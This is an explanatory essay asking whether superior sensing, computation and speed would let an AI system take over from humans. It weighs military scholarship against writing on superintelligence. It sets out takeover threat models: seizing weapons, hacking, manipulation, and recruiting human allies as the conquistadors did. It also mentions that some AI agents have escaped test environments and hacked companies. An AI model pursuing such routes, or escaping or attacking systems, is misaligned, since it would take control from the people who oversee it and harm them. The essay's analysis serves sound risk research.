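# Does a large information advantage make an AI system decisively powerful against humans?

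## What the question asks

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeover means that an AI system, or many acting together, gains control that humans cannot take back. Accounts of how this could happen often assume that a system that senses more, computes more and decides faster than people would overpower them. Military scholars have argued over a similar assumption for thirty years, since a US-led coalition routed Iraq's army in 1991 and some observers credited technology and information with the result. Their dispute is useful for thinking about AI because there has been no AI takeover to study, while the military scholars have evidence from battles, casualty counts and simulations.

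An information advantage means knowing more than an opponent about the situation, and turning that knowledge into decisions better or faster. It has three parts. Sensing is the collection of observations, by camera, radar, satellite or network tap. Computation turns observations into estimates, forecasts and plans. Speed is how quickly observations lead to decisions. A side can lead in one part without leading in the others. In chess both players see the same board, and AI systems still win because they process the position better, as the military analyst Paul Scharre points out in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*. Their lead is in computation, not sensing. An army with excellent satellites and a slow headquarters is strong in sensing but weak in speed.

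Military definitions tend to be broader. In the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *ADP 3-13, Information* (2023), the advantage belongs to the force that understands, decides and acts more effectively than its opponent. The Army's formal wording, given in *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information*, is about holding the initiative in "situational understanding, decision making, and relevant actor behavior", and the last item includes how enemies and bystanders behave. These definitions suit a commander, who wants all of these at once, but they are too broad for asking whether information produces power. A force that already acts more effectively than its enemy and steers the enemy's behaviour is winning, so the definitions already include the outcome in question. The narrower meaning covers only what happens up to the decision and leaves the results open.

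### From observation to control

Turning information into power takes several steps. Someone has to observe a situation, predict how it will develop, decide what to do, act on the decision (physically or over a computer network), and then keep what they gained while other people try to undo it. An advantage at one step does not automatically carry over to the next.

A driver on a motorway sees on her phone that there has been a crash four miles ahead, which most of the people around her do not know. She still cannot tell how soon the police will clear the road, so observing more than they do gives her little help in predicting the delay. Suppose she guesses correctly that the wait will be long and decides to turn off. If the next exit is beyond the crash, she has to sit in the same queue as everyone else. If the exit comes before the crash, she gets away, but within ten minutes the other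 drivers with the same app have followed her and filled the side road.

Chess leaves most of this out. Both players see everything, a move happens as soon as a player chooses it, and checkmate is final, so the game tests prediction and decision but not observation or action. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, uses this point in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) to object that the literature on AI safety sometimes treats the physical world as a chessboard, where the cleverer player is sure to win even if nobody can say how. Hauling material across the globe takes time however good the plan is, and preparations for a worldwide attack are hard to conceal. Kaveh is arguing against a scenario in which an AI kills everyone by 2030, and these obstacles matter more on a short schedule than on a long one. Still, anyone who argues that superior intelligence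 leads to victory should also explain how the AI would carry out its decisions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about AI in general in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain runs from gains in capability to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arrive when people deploy the systems. Even at the end of that chain, an information advantage is often temporary because the opponent is looking for one too, as the U.S. Army manual warns.

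### Power, takeover and decisive advantage

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance. It overlaps with the ability to solve problems, but the two differ because an enemy, unlike a theorem, adapts when someone comes close to succeeding.

Takeover is a narrower idea than "loss of control", the more common phrase in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that phrase for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It also notes that experts differ greatly on how likely this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system seeks power and resists correction, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure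 or out of trust. Loss of control can also be partial. People can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), and losing it at a low level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a firm may lose control of its purchasing software while the state keeps control of the firm.

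The standard term for the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his argument that a project gains this advantage when its capability runs far enough ahead of its rivals', and that a faster takeoff, meaning a quicker climb to superintelligence, widens the gap. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a very advanced AI system might dominate competitors who had only current AI but give no decisive advantage over competitors slightly behind.

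An AI's capability may also give no one an advantage. Grace imagines an AI whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity but are controlled by different owners, so nobody can use their combined capability. On the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates how large an advantage a small group would need. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive, doing ten trillion dollars' worth of work, to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, he reckons, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A commenter replied that the team need not outgrow the whole economy if it could gain control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what it could not make. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that a firm rich enough to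 alarm governments is more likely to have its own assets confiscated. Both accept that a sudden, unexpected jump in capability would change the odds.

"World domination" is hard to test for, so Pimpale proposes a narrower standard in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing to develop its own. Such an actor will eventually dominate even if its lead is modest at first. Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so, but Pimpale combines them, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use is no advantage. The early Cold War shows why willingness matters. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers argued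 for a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths.

The same weapon can therefore be decisive for one group and useless to another. A bioweapon that spared only a chosen few might serve a terrorist group, but a democracy would rule it out. An advantage can also meet the test without a war, for instance through an enforceable treaty that put all advanced AI in one joint project. The holder must also escape retaliation, either because the victim's leaders cannot or will not order a second strike, because the victim's surviving weapons cannot deliver one, or because the strike would not hurt the attacker in a way it cares about.

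These conditions are demanding enough that a catastrophe can fall short of them. For example, an AI that destroyed itself and most of humanity in the same attack would not have dominated anyone.

### A state with AI, and an AI on its own

People often argue about AI and power without saying who holds the power. A state may use AI against another state, or an AI system may act against people, including its makers. In his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of the research organisation RAND lists a "wonder weapon" in a state's hands and an AI that behaves as an independent actor as separate problems. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace the split to an assumption about whether a state that builds superintelligence will keep control of it. Believers in what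 they call the dominance doctrine think that the first state to build it will keep control and overpower its rivals. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and extent of AI development but expect the state to lose control.

The two cases therefore share a premise, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) use in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue against racing to build superintelligence. They say a system able to defeat the militaries of great powers would also threaten the state that built it. They add that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities increased suddenly, since gradual gains would let other states keep up, and only if it could undermine nuclear deterrents.

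The premise does not specify each side's starting position. In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help plan operations, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is a striking gain in speed, and the United States carried out the strikes with aircraft, munitions, bases and crews it already had.

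An AI acting for itself would have to get hold of such things. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, describes three routes: taking control of existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening armed forces into standing down. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he judges that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control over the internet and the power grid. His judgment is good evidence about one army's present equipment, but weaker evidence about an army that has spent ten years automating itself. Steckler thinks automation is unlikely to go far enough to change his conclusion.

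Most military evidence concerns states, so it applies to an AI only with some care. Distance, ammunition, terrain and an enemy's ability to hide constrain any attacker, and findings about these limits should carry over. Findings about who wins may not, because an AI differs from a state in ways that could help or hurt it. It begins without territory or troops, and it runs on data centres and power stations that people operate. But it can copy itself, it has no cities for an enemy to threaten, and it may already be working inside its opponent's computers before the opponent knows there is a contest. The gap between people and a superintelligence could also be far larger than the differences in sensors and staffs between human armies in past wars.

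### Three positions

As of late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and some have escaped their test environments and hacked companies. AI systems are also speeding up research, and *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. No AI system has yet seized hard power, and there are three competing positions on what that would take.

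One view is that superior information is enough to make an AI system decisively powerful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how public speakers reason about AI risk, found a version of this view among the pessimists, who argue that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it or contest its decisions. The military version is old and still has defenders. Goldman and Grossman urge armed forces in *From Data to Victory* (2026) to race for "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and using those models in military systems.

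The opposing view is that force employment decides the outcome, meaning the doctrine, tactics and skill with which a military uses its people and weapons. The political scientist Stephen Biddle is its best-known advocate. On this view, information helps, but a skilled opponent can take away most of the benefit. Some recent advice on AI fits this view fairly well. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues at RAND, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, mission command (leaving subordinates free to decide) and cyber resilience.

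The remaining position also depends on scale, and holds that AI's power would come from its numbers and from what people hand over to it. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" literally, to mean that humanity is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. It argues that AI of merely human ability could do this by coming to rival human civilisation in population and resources. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* covers a slower variant called "gradual disempowerment", in which people give up control piece by piece, without any attack, as AI systems replace them in the economy and in government.

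These positions differ on matters of fact. If information alone won the 1991 Gulf War, the clumsiness of the Iraqi defence should have made little difference to the result. If information can replace force, combat models should show how much information makes up for a given shortage of force, and an outnumbered side with that much better information should win. For an information advantage to be decisive, sensors must also find people who are trying hard to hide, and forecasts must keep improving with more computation rather than being limited by unpredictable events. Cyberattack is the difficult case for the argument that friction limits the value of information, because knowing about a flaw is almost all an attacker needs.

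## The case that superior information is enough to win

In the 1990s, defence analysts gave detailed reasons why the better-informed side should win. Some writers on superintelligence have since used the analysts' main example, the Gulf War.

### The revolution in military affairs

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) expected the advantage in future wars to go to the side that knows more and can "disperse the fog of war yet enshroud an adversary in it", where the fog of war is a commander's uncertainty about what is happening. They thought mass had decided the First World War, when industry produced massive armies, and mobility had decided the Second, when mechanisation produced tank campaigns. They expected neither to decide future wars.

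Arquilla and Ronfeldt's historical model was the thirteenth-century Mongol army, which conquered much of Asia although its enemies often outnumbered it. Mongol commanders took great care to learn where the enemy was and to hide their own position until they attacked, and mounted messengers called arrow riders kept widely separated columns in touch. Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that this knowledge made up for the Mongols' smaller numbers. But the Mongols were also superb horsemen, and their scouts and messengers relied on fast horses, so the case cannot show how much the same knowledge would have helped an army on foot.

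The thesis that precision weapons and information superiority had changed what decides wars became known as the "revolution in military affairs". In 1994 the analyst Andrew Krepinevich set demanding conditions for such a revolution. New technology had to enter a significant number of military systems, and armed forces had to change how they operated and organised themselves. Others were less careful. Colonel John Warden, the lead planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, announced an era of "hyper-war" in which American forces could find an enemy at any hour and strike with precision.

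*Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster, 2003), a critical study by a serving US Army officer, collected the official terms that followed. One definition of information superiority was enough dominance to operate "without effective opposition", which has the same fault as the Army's recent doctrine because it counts winning as part of being well informed. "Dominant battlespace knowledge" was more specific, so a war could at least prove claims about it wrong. It meant awareness of everything in an area that bears on a decision, plus the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the results of combat with very high confidence.

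In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, Admiral William Owens (1996), then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained how the advantage was supposed to work. He divided the new equipment into three groups: sensors, command networks that turn sensor data into understanding and orders, and precision weapons. The Pentagon bought these items one by one, but Owens thought their value lay in combining them. Sensors find a target, the network assigns a suitable weapon, and the sensors then check the damage, which makes the next strike more effective. If a force repeats this cycle faster than its enemy can decide, the enemy is reacting to a situation that has already changed.

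Owens argued that the side that significantly reduces its fog and friction relative to its opponent will win, even though nobody will ever understand a battlefield completely and weapons will still fail. (Friction is the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the mishaps and delays that make simple things difficult in war.) He was bolder in his later book, *Lifting the Fog of War*. Publishers Weekly's review describes him as optimistic about eliminating fog and friction, and adds that this might owe something to his new job running an information systems company.

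Owens also answered critics who said that opponents would adapt. He agreed that every military advantage eventually erodes, but argued that this one helps a force adapt, because whoever sees the results of their actions sooner also learns sooner. Others said that a networked force could be hacked, and he pointed to backup systems and to fibre-optic cable, which is hard to tap unnoticed. Critics also objected that the method suited only open desert and an inept enemy. He replied that forces may be harder to find in a city or a jungle, but that better sensors are still an advantage there.

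The reply about learning is good, and it would apply more strongly to an AI system that can learn from thousands of attempts at once. The reply about cities weakens the original claim. If sensors help less where people can hide, the value of an information advantage depends on the terrain and the opponent, and "the better-informed side will win" becomes "the better-informed side will do better than it otherwise would". In *From Revolution to Reality*, Laird (2026) reviews four decades of American military power and concludes that the swift, clean victories promised in the 1990s did not arrive.

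A newer version of the argument emphasises models instead of information. Goldman and Grossman call analytic superiority the critical element in modern military superiority, and they include in it both building one's own data and models and degrading the enemy's. Their examples go back to the Second World War, when British controllers used a simple rule called the "Tizzy angle" to steer fighters towards German bombers. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the bombers' altitude was known. In Iraq in 2007, the US National Security Agency began to combine intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, which cut the time information took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

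Their account of the war in Ukraine gives less support to the idea of a lasting lead. In 2024 Ukraine fitted drones with image-recognition software that could lock on to a target and steer the last stretch alone, which made Russian jamming of the radio link ineffective. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage by guiding its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. They expected the situation to have changed again by the time their article appeared.

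Goldman and Grossman also disagree with most AI writers about what kind of superiority counts. They say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can, gives no advantage in warfare by itself, and that a "good enough" model already working in a weapon or a headquarters beats a better one in a laboratory. They also note that war produces little high-quality training data. So even current believers in the military version of the argument hold that superior information wins only if someone gets the analysis to a force that can use it.

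### From armies to superintelligence

Anyone who thinks an AI system could overpower people by itself has to explain where its weapons would come from, which the military writers could take for granted. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attempts this with a list of six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving one's own abilities), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these superpowers if it far exceeds people at the whole task.

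Most of the list describes ways to obtain things that a computer program lacks. Hacking can get it computers and money, social manipulation can get it human help, and research can get it weapons. A system that began with only the ability to improve itself could use that to gain the other abilities. However, all of this assumes that the system has these abilities to a great enough degree, and the list does not show how much persuasion or hacking can achieve against people who are on their guard.

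Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more concerned with states that have superintelligence than with an AI acting alone. His 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War to show the advantage of a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

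The arithmetic is reasonable given its assumptions. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of normal progress. A one-year lead would equal only ten, unless progress were even faster.

A bigger problem is that the coalition's lead was only partly in information. Aschenbrenner's list of its advantages includes better sensors, longer-sighted tank scopes and superior reconnaissance, which are matters of information, but also stealth and better fighter jets, which mostly are not. The coalition had also built this equipment in quantity and trained crews to use it, whereas a superintelligence that designed the weapons of 2050 would still have to build them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly and produce billions of drones, but then the argument depends on production as much as on knowledge.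 He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down", but replies that a decisive advantage does not require godlike technology. Military scholars also dispute his larger assumption that technology explains the result in 1991.

Katzke and Futerman group his conclusion with a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

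Other writers expect the advantage to come from a single invention. Mitre asked US senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top one per cent of humans. His "wonder weapon" is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) separates such weapons by how far their effects reach:

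- "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still work. Possible sources include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones.
- A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance too, and leaves rivals subject to the owner's will.

Amadori and colleagues found a similar range of hopes among believers in the dominance doctrine. Some expect new weapons of mass destruction, and some expect defences good enough to undermine mutual nuclear deterrence. Amadori and colleagues also list "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. These machines would give an advantage by making the enemy's information worse, as Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed in 1993.

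These weapons depend on information to very different degrees. A cyberweapon is almost entirely knowledge, whereas a missile shield also needs thousands of interceptors. In the same testimony, Mitre says that the history of military innovation favours those who can adopt a new technology over those who achieve the breakthrough. An AI without an army would have nobody to adopt its inventions unless it could persuade or compel people to do so.

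### The shared argument

Written out as an argument about an AI system acting for itself, the position has six premises:

1. The system will know far more than people about the situations that matter, or will turn what it knows into decisions far better or faster. (Empirical)
2. It will therefore predict well how people, institutions and physical systems will respond to what it does. (Empirical)
3. Those predictions will give it plans that people cannot match. (Empirical)
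4. It will have, or be able to get, the means to carry out the plans, such as weapons, money, machines or people who obey it. (Empirical)
5. People will not be able to cancel the advantage by hiding, adapting, copying it or cutting off the system's resources. (Empirical)
6. A system that can carry out its plans against people who cannot counter them can bring about what it wants against their resistance. (True by the definition of power)

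If all six hold on a large enough scale, the system has a decisive strategic advantage. The last is a matter of definition, so the case depends on the other five.

The claim about knowledge is easier to accept for computation and speed than for sensing, because an AI detects only what someone's instruments record.

Prediction requires more than a good picture of the present. McMaster borrows an example from Clausewitz, that before the fighting starts, a commander cannot know whether the first blow will strengthen or break the enemy's resolve. Even a map of every enemy position would not show how people will react. A superintelligence might guess much better than a general, but the revolution in military affairs offers no evidence of how much better, because its sensors were built to find vehicles rather than detect intentions.

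A side that predicts well may still make bad decisions. Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book, compares the transparent battlefield to financial markets, where rich and clever traders look at the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Schrage also recalls that in one of the first battles of the Gulf War, nearly everyone who needed a radio had one, and the network clogged immediately because they all tried to talk. In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, although a US radar aircraft was watching the area. The radar crew seldom trained as a team, and the helicopters' identification equipment apparently failed.

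This objection is strong against a plan for reforming the Pentagon but weaker against AI takeover. Schrage traces much of the trouble to armed services with different values, doctrines and habits. A single AI system might have no such divisions, though several systems with different owners could have many.

The premises about getting the means and about people being unable to respond have the least direct evidence, because no AI system has yet seized hard power from people who were trying to stop it. Believers usually infer both from the earlier premises, reasoning that a good enough planner will find some way to get what it needs and will have prepared for whatever people do in reply. Critics then ask what the plan would be. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that people can foresee losing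 to a superintelligence without foreseeing how, just as someone playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do things that people do not yet know are possible, since nobody fully knows the rules of biology or the human mind.

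Believers are right that a hole in one takeover story does not refute the position, because a superior planner that saw the hole would choose a different route. But people trust chess programs because of a long record of games played under fixed rules, in which both sides start with the same pieces. If a program started without most of its pieces, the forecast would be much less certain, even though the program was just as skilled. An AI that starts without territory, troops or factories may be in that position. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion only if the AI's skill is great enough to make up for what it lacks at the start, and we can't learn from chess how great that would have to be. Believers also cite two historical cases in which the side with greater intelligence or cunning did acquire the means it lacked.

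### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide what happens to chimpanzees. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, gives the usual explanation that intelligence let humans outcompete physically stronger species. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would put humans in the position of those species.

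David Chapman argues that the timing contradicts this reasoning. Humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. The great increase in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from people being born cleverer either. If Chapman is right, intelligence alone gave our ancestors rather little power, and their power came from knowledge, tools and institutions built up over many generations.

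Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to accumulate culture and have built nothing comparable, so human-like intelligence does seem necessary, even if it was not sufficient. An AI system also would not have to wait for culture to develop, because it learns from humanity's written record during training, and each copy can immediately share what it discovers with the others.

That shortens the delay but doesn't remove its cause. Much of what people inherit consists of physical assets, such as mines, power stations and ports, and organisations whose members are used to working together. An AI can read about all of these, but it still has to get control of them. The comparison with chimpanzees is also a poor guide to how a struggle would go, because chimpanzees never knew they were in one. They did not build humans, could not switch them off and had no chance to inspect early versions of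 them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a closer comparison, since both sides were human and knew they were fighting. Kokotajlo (2020) uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a very large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and seized him.

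Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, does not think that weapons can explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered it if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests, which had taught them which promises they could break and which outrages people would put up with.

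Readers of the essay objected that he had left out disease. Smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor, his successor and most of the other leaders. Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession that followed. In Mexico, smallpox struck between Cortés's flight from the capital and his final assault on it. One reader added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs, and attributed the difference to immunity.

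Kokotajlo first accepted part of this and limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. His success shows that disease was not always necessary. But Afonso, the only one of the three to succeed without an epidemic, wanted harbours rather than whole empires and had more support from home than the other two.

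The other objection is that Cortés relied on native allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of the army. One could fairly describe the conquest as a war by the Aztecs' local enemies and discontented subjects, with Spanish help.

Kokotajlo answers that recruiting those people was the skill in question. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too, so the conqueror does not need to be stronger than everyone at once. A participant in the discussion compared this to an epidemic, arguing that once the advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest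 depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage was. That would explain how a force that looked able to beat an enemy ten times its size defeated empires about ten thousand times larger.

This is a good answer, but it gives the conquistadors too much credit. Another participant pointed out that the native peoples were rivals looking for allies against one another, and especially against whichever was strongest. The Aztecs had never conquered the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important partners, and the two peoples were already at war when he arrived, so the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to use him. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies. Recruitment on this scale needs skill, but it also needs a deeply divided population with something to gain.

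Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, yet he defeated the Aztecs, who knew the terrain, the politics and the languages. The conquest is therefore not evidence that better observation wins. At most, it supports a claim about judgement and experience, which belong to the computation side of an information advantage. Kokotajlo himself uses this point when he argues that an AI that knew little about the world at first could still be dangerous if it learned quickly.

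*Precedents for the Unprecedented* further argues that a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had, and so could do more with as little. This is plausible for planning, but Cortés could also lead men in person, hold a hostage and fight, and a program would need others to do these things for it. Kokotajlo allows for this when he imagines what a takeover might look like. In his scenario, people with AI advisers win a war against people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress those who do not.

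## The case that how forces are used decides

The rival view, that how forces are used decides battles, rests mainly on Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004). Biddle wanted to know why armies with similar weapons get such different results. He pointed out that the usual measures of national capability, such as the size of an army or an economy, predict the winner about as well as a coin toss. He thought this was because they leave out what an army does with its equipment.

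### Surviving modern firepower

By about 1900, rifles, machine guns and artillery had made it suicidal for large bodies of men to cross open ground. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British forces killed or wounded more than 25,000 Mahdist fighters and lost 48 dead and 382 wounded, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). In 1914 the European armies used such weapons against one another. They had designed their forces to move (Dougherty, *Achieving Breakthrough*, 2026), but within months they were digging trenches. Weapons have improved enormously since then, and Biddle sees the same trend continuing, with each improvement extending the range at which exposed troops die.

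A trench protects soldiers but doesn't help them advance. By 1918 the armies had worked out how to move under fire, and Biddle calls their methods the modern system. Attackers look for cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which hides them from the enemy. The ground rarely offers enough of either for hundreds of men moving in a line, so they split into small units that each pick their own way between ditches, walls and folds in the land. Spreading out also means a shell hits a few people instead of dozens.

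A unit eventually has to cross a gap in cover. Other troops fire at the defenders to make them keep their heads down ("suppression") while the unit runs across. Attackers also mix different kinds of weapons so that each makes up for another's weakness ("combined arms"). A tank can destroy the machine-gun post that is holding up the infantry, and the infantry can clear out the hidden anti-tank team that would have destroyed the tank.

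Defenders use the same methods and add depth, reserves and counterattack. An army that puts everyone in the front trench can lose the whole position in a single attack. If it places its troops in successive positions over several miles, an attacker who takes the first still has to take the next, with tired men and delayed supplies. The delay gives the reserves, troops held back from the early fighting, time to reach the threatened sector and counterattack while the attackers are disorganised. The defender needs depth and reserves because an attacker can thin out most of its own line and concentrate at a point of its choosing. They therefore partly substitute for information, since a defender that has them can survive being wrong about where the attack will come.

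Many armies don't use these methods, partly because the methods have drawbacks. Scattered troops move slowly and are hard to command, soldiers in reserve are not firing at the enemy, and a defence in depth begins by giving up ground, which a government with towns near the border may refuse to do. The methods are also hard to carry out. *Conventional and Interstate Warfare*, a Harvard lecture by Chenoweth, Cohen and colleagues (2024), lists among the requirements independent decisions by thousands of junior officers, close coordination between dispersed units on the move, mastery of very different weapons, and trust, since superiors can hardly monitor their juniors. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to train thousands of officers to act without orders.

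### What the theory predicts

Biddle predicts that as weapons improve, the gap in real military power will keep growing between armies that use the modern system and armies that do not. He expects newer weapons to change the results much less when both armies use the system.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a new weapon raises the chance of hitting an exposed soldier from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. If an army leaves half its troops exposed, its loss rate (casualties in a battle as a share of the troops committed) rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. If it exposes only one soldier in fifty, its loss rate rises from 0.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Losses quadruple in both cases, but the gap between the two loss rates grows from 4.8 to 19.2 percentage points, and the army with fewer exposed troops can go on fighting much as before.

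In this theory, technology matters a great deal, but mostly against forces that make mistakes. In a 1996 analysis of the Gulf War, quoted by The Diplomat, Biddle wrote that the new weapons gave "a new ability to exploit mistakes", and that a highly skilled force is to an important degree insulated from variations in the enemy's technology. A poorly equipped army can also do well if its commanders handle it well, as the North Vietnamese army did between 1965 and 1972. Biddle treats numbers similarly, arguing that a larger army gains little from its size if its soldiers die before they can fight.

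Biddle's prediction holds only as long as skilled troops can still hide. Better sensors would expose more soldiers, whereas deadlier weapons only raise the chance of killing those already exposed. By the same arithmetic, if sensors could find half of the skilled army's troops however carefully they hid, that army would also lose 20 per cent, and its skill at hiding would no longer reduce its losses. An AI system with far better sensing and computation might undermine troops' ability to hide.

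### How well the theory has done

Biddle tested the theory on battles where it and rival theories predict different results. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British near Saint-Quentin and broke through without any great lead in numbers or technology, although such attacks had nearly always failed in the previous three years. In Operation Goodwood, near Caen in Normandy in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but their massed armour stalled against a deep defence and lost many tanks. Biddle also used computer simulations of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, which let analysts change the two sides' tactics independently of their equipment.

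Case studies like these risk circular reasoning, because people who know that an army won are tempted to call it skilled. Statistics can help only if someone has recorded what armies did in many battles, and the records are patchy. The main dataset available to Biddle covered 381 battles from 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century. The United States, Israel or Germany fought in 85 per cent of those battles, and only one battle came from the Vietnam War.

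For *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz collected new data on how each side used its forces, in both tactics and larger operations, in decisive battles fought between 1917 and 2003. They found that armies using the modern system were more likely to win, which supported Biddle's argument.

This is the most direct statistical test of the theory, but it has two weaknesses. Grauer and Horowitz chose decisive battles, which can be identified only by knowing how the war ended. They also recorded only who won, which can hide how well each army fought. In 1979 China's larger army won the campaign for Lang Son in northern Vietnam, but the Vietnamese inflicted such losses that China decided not to go on to Hanoi. In the Winter War of 1939–40 the larger Soviet army beat Finland while suffering more than five casualties for each one it inflicted.

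*Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (2015) later tested the formal model in Biddle's book, a set of equations for predicting the outcome of an offensive, against the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008. The model's results did not match what happened. The article concludes that technology and tactics may not be enough to explain a battle, and suggests that morale and unit cohesion, the bonds that keep soldiers fighting together, also matter. One short war cannot refute a general theory, but other evidence makes this explanation plausible. Chenoweth and colleagues report that in conventional ground battles since 1939 the median participant lost only 14 per cent of its available forces. Most armies stop fighting long before the enemy has destroyed them, so the result depends on when people decide to give up as well as on how many are hit.

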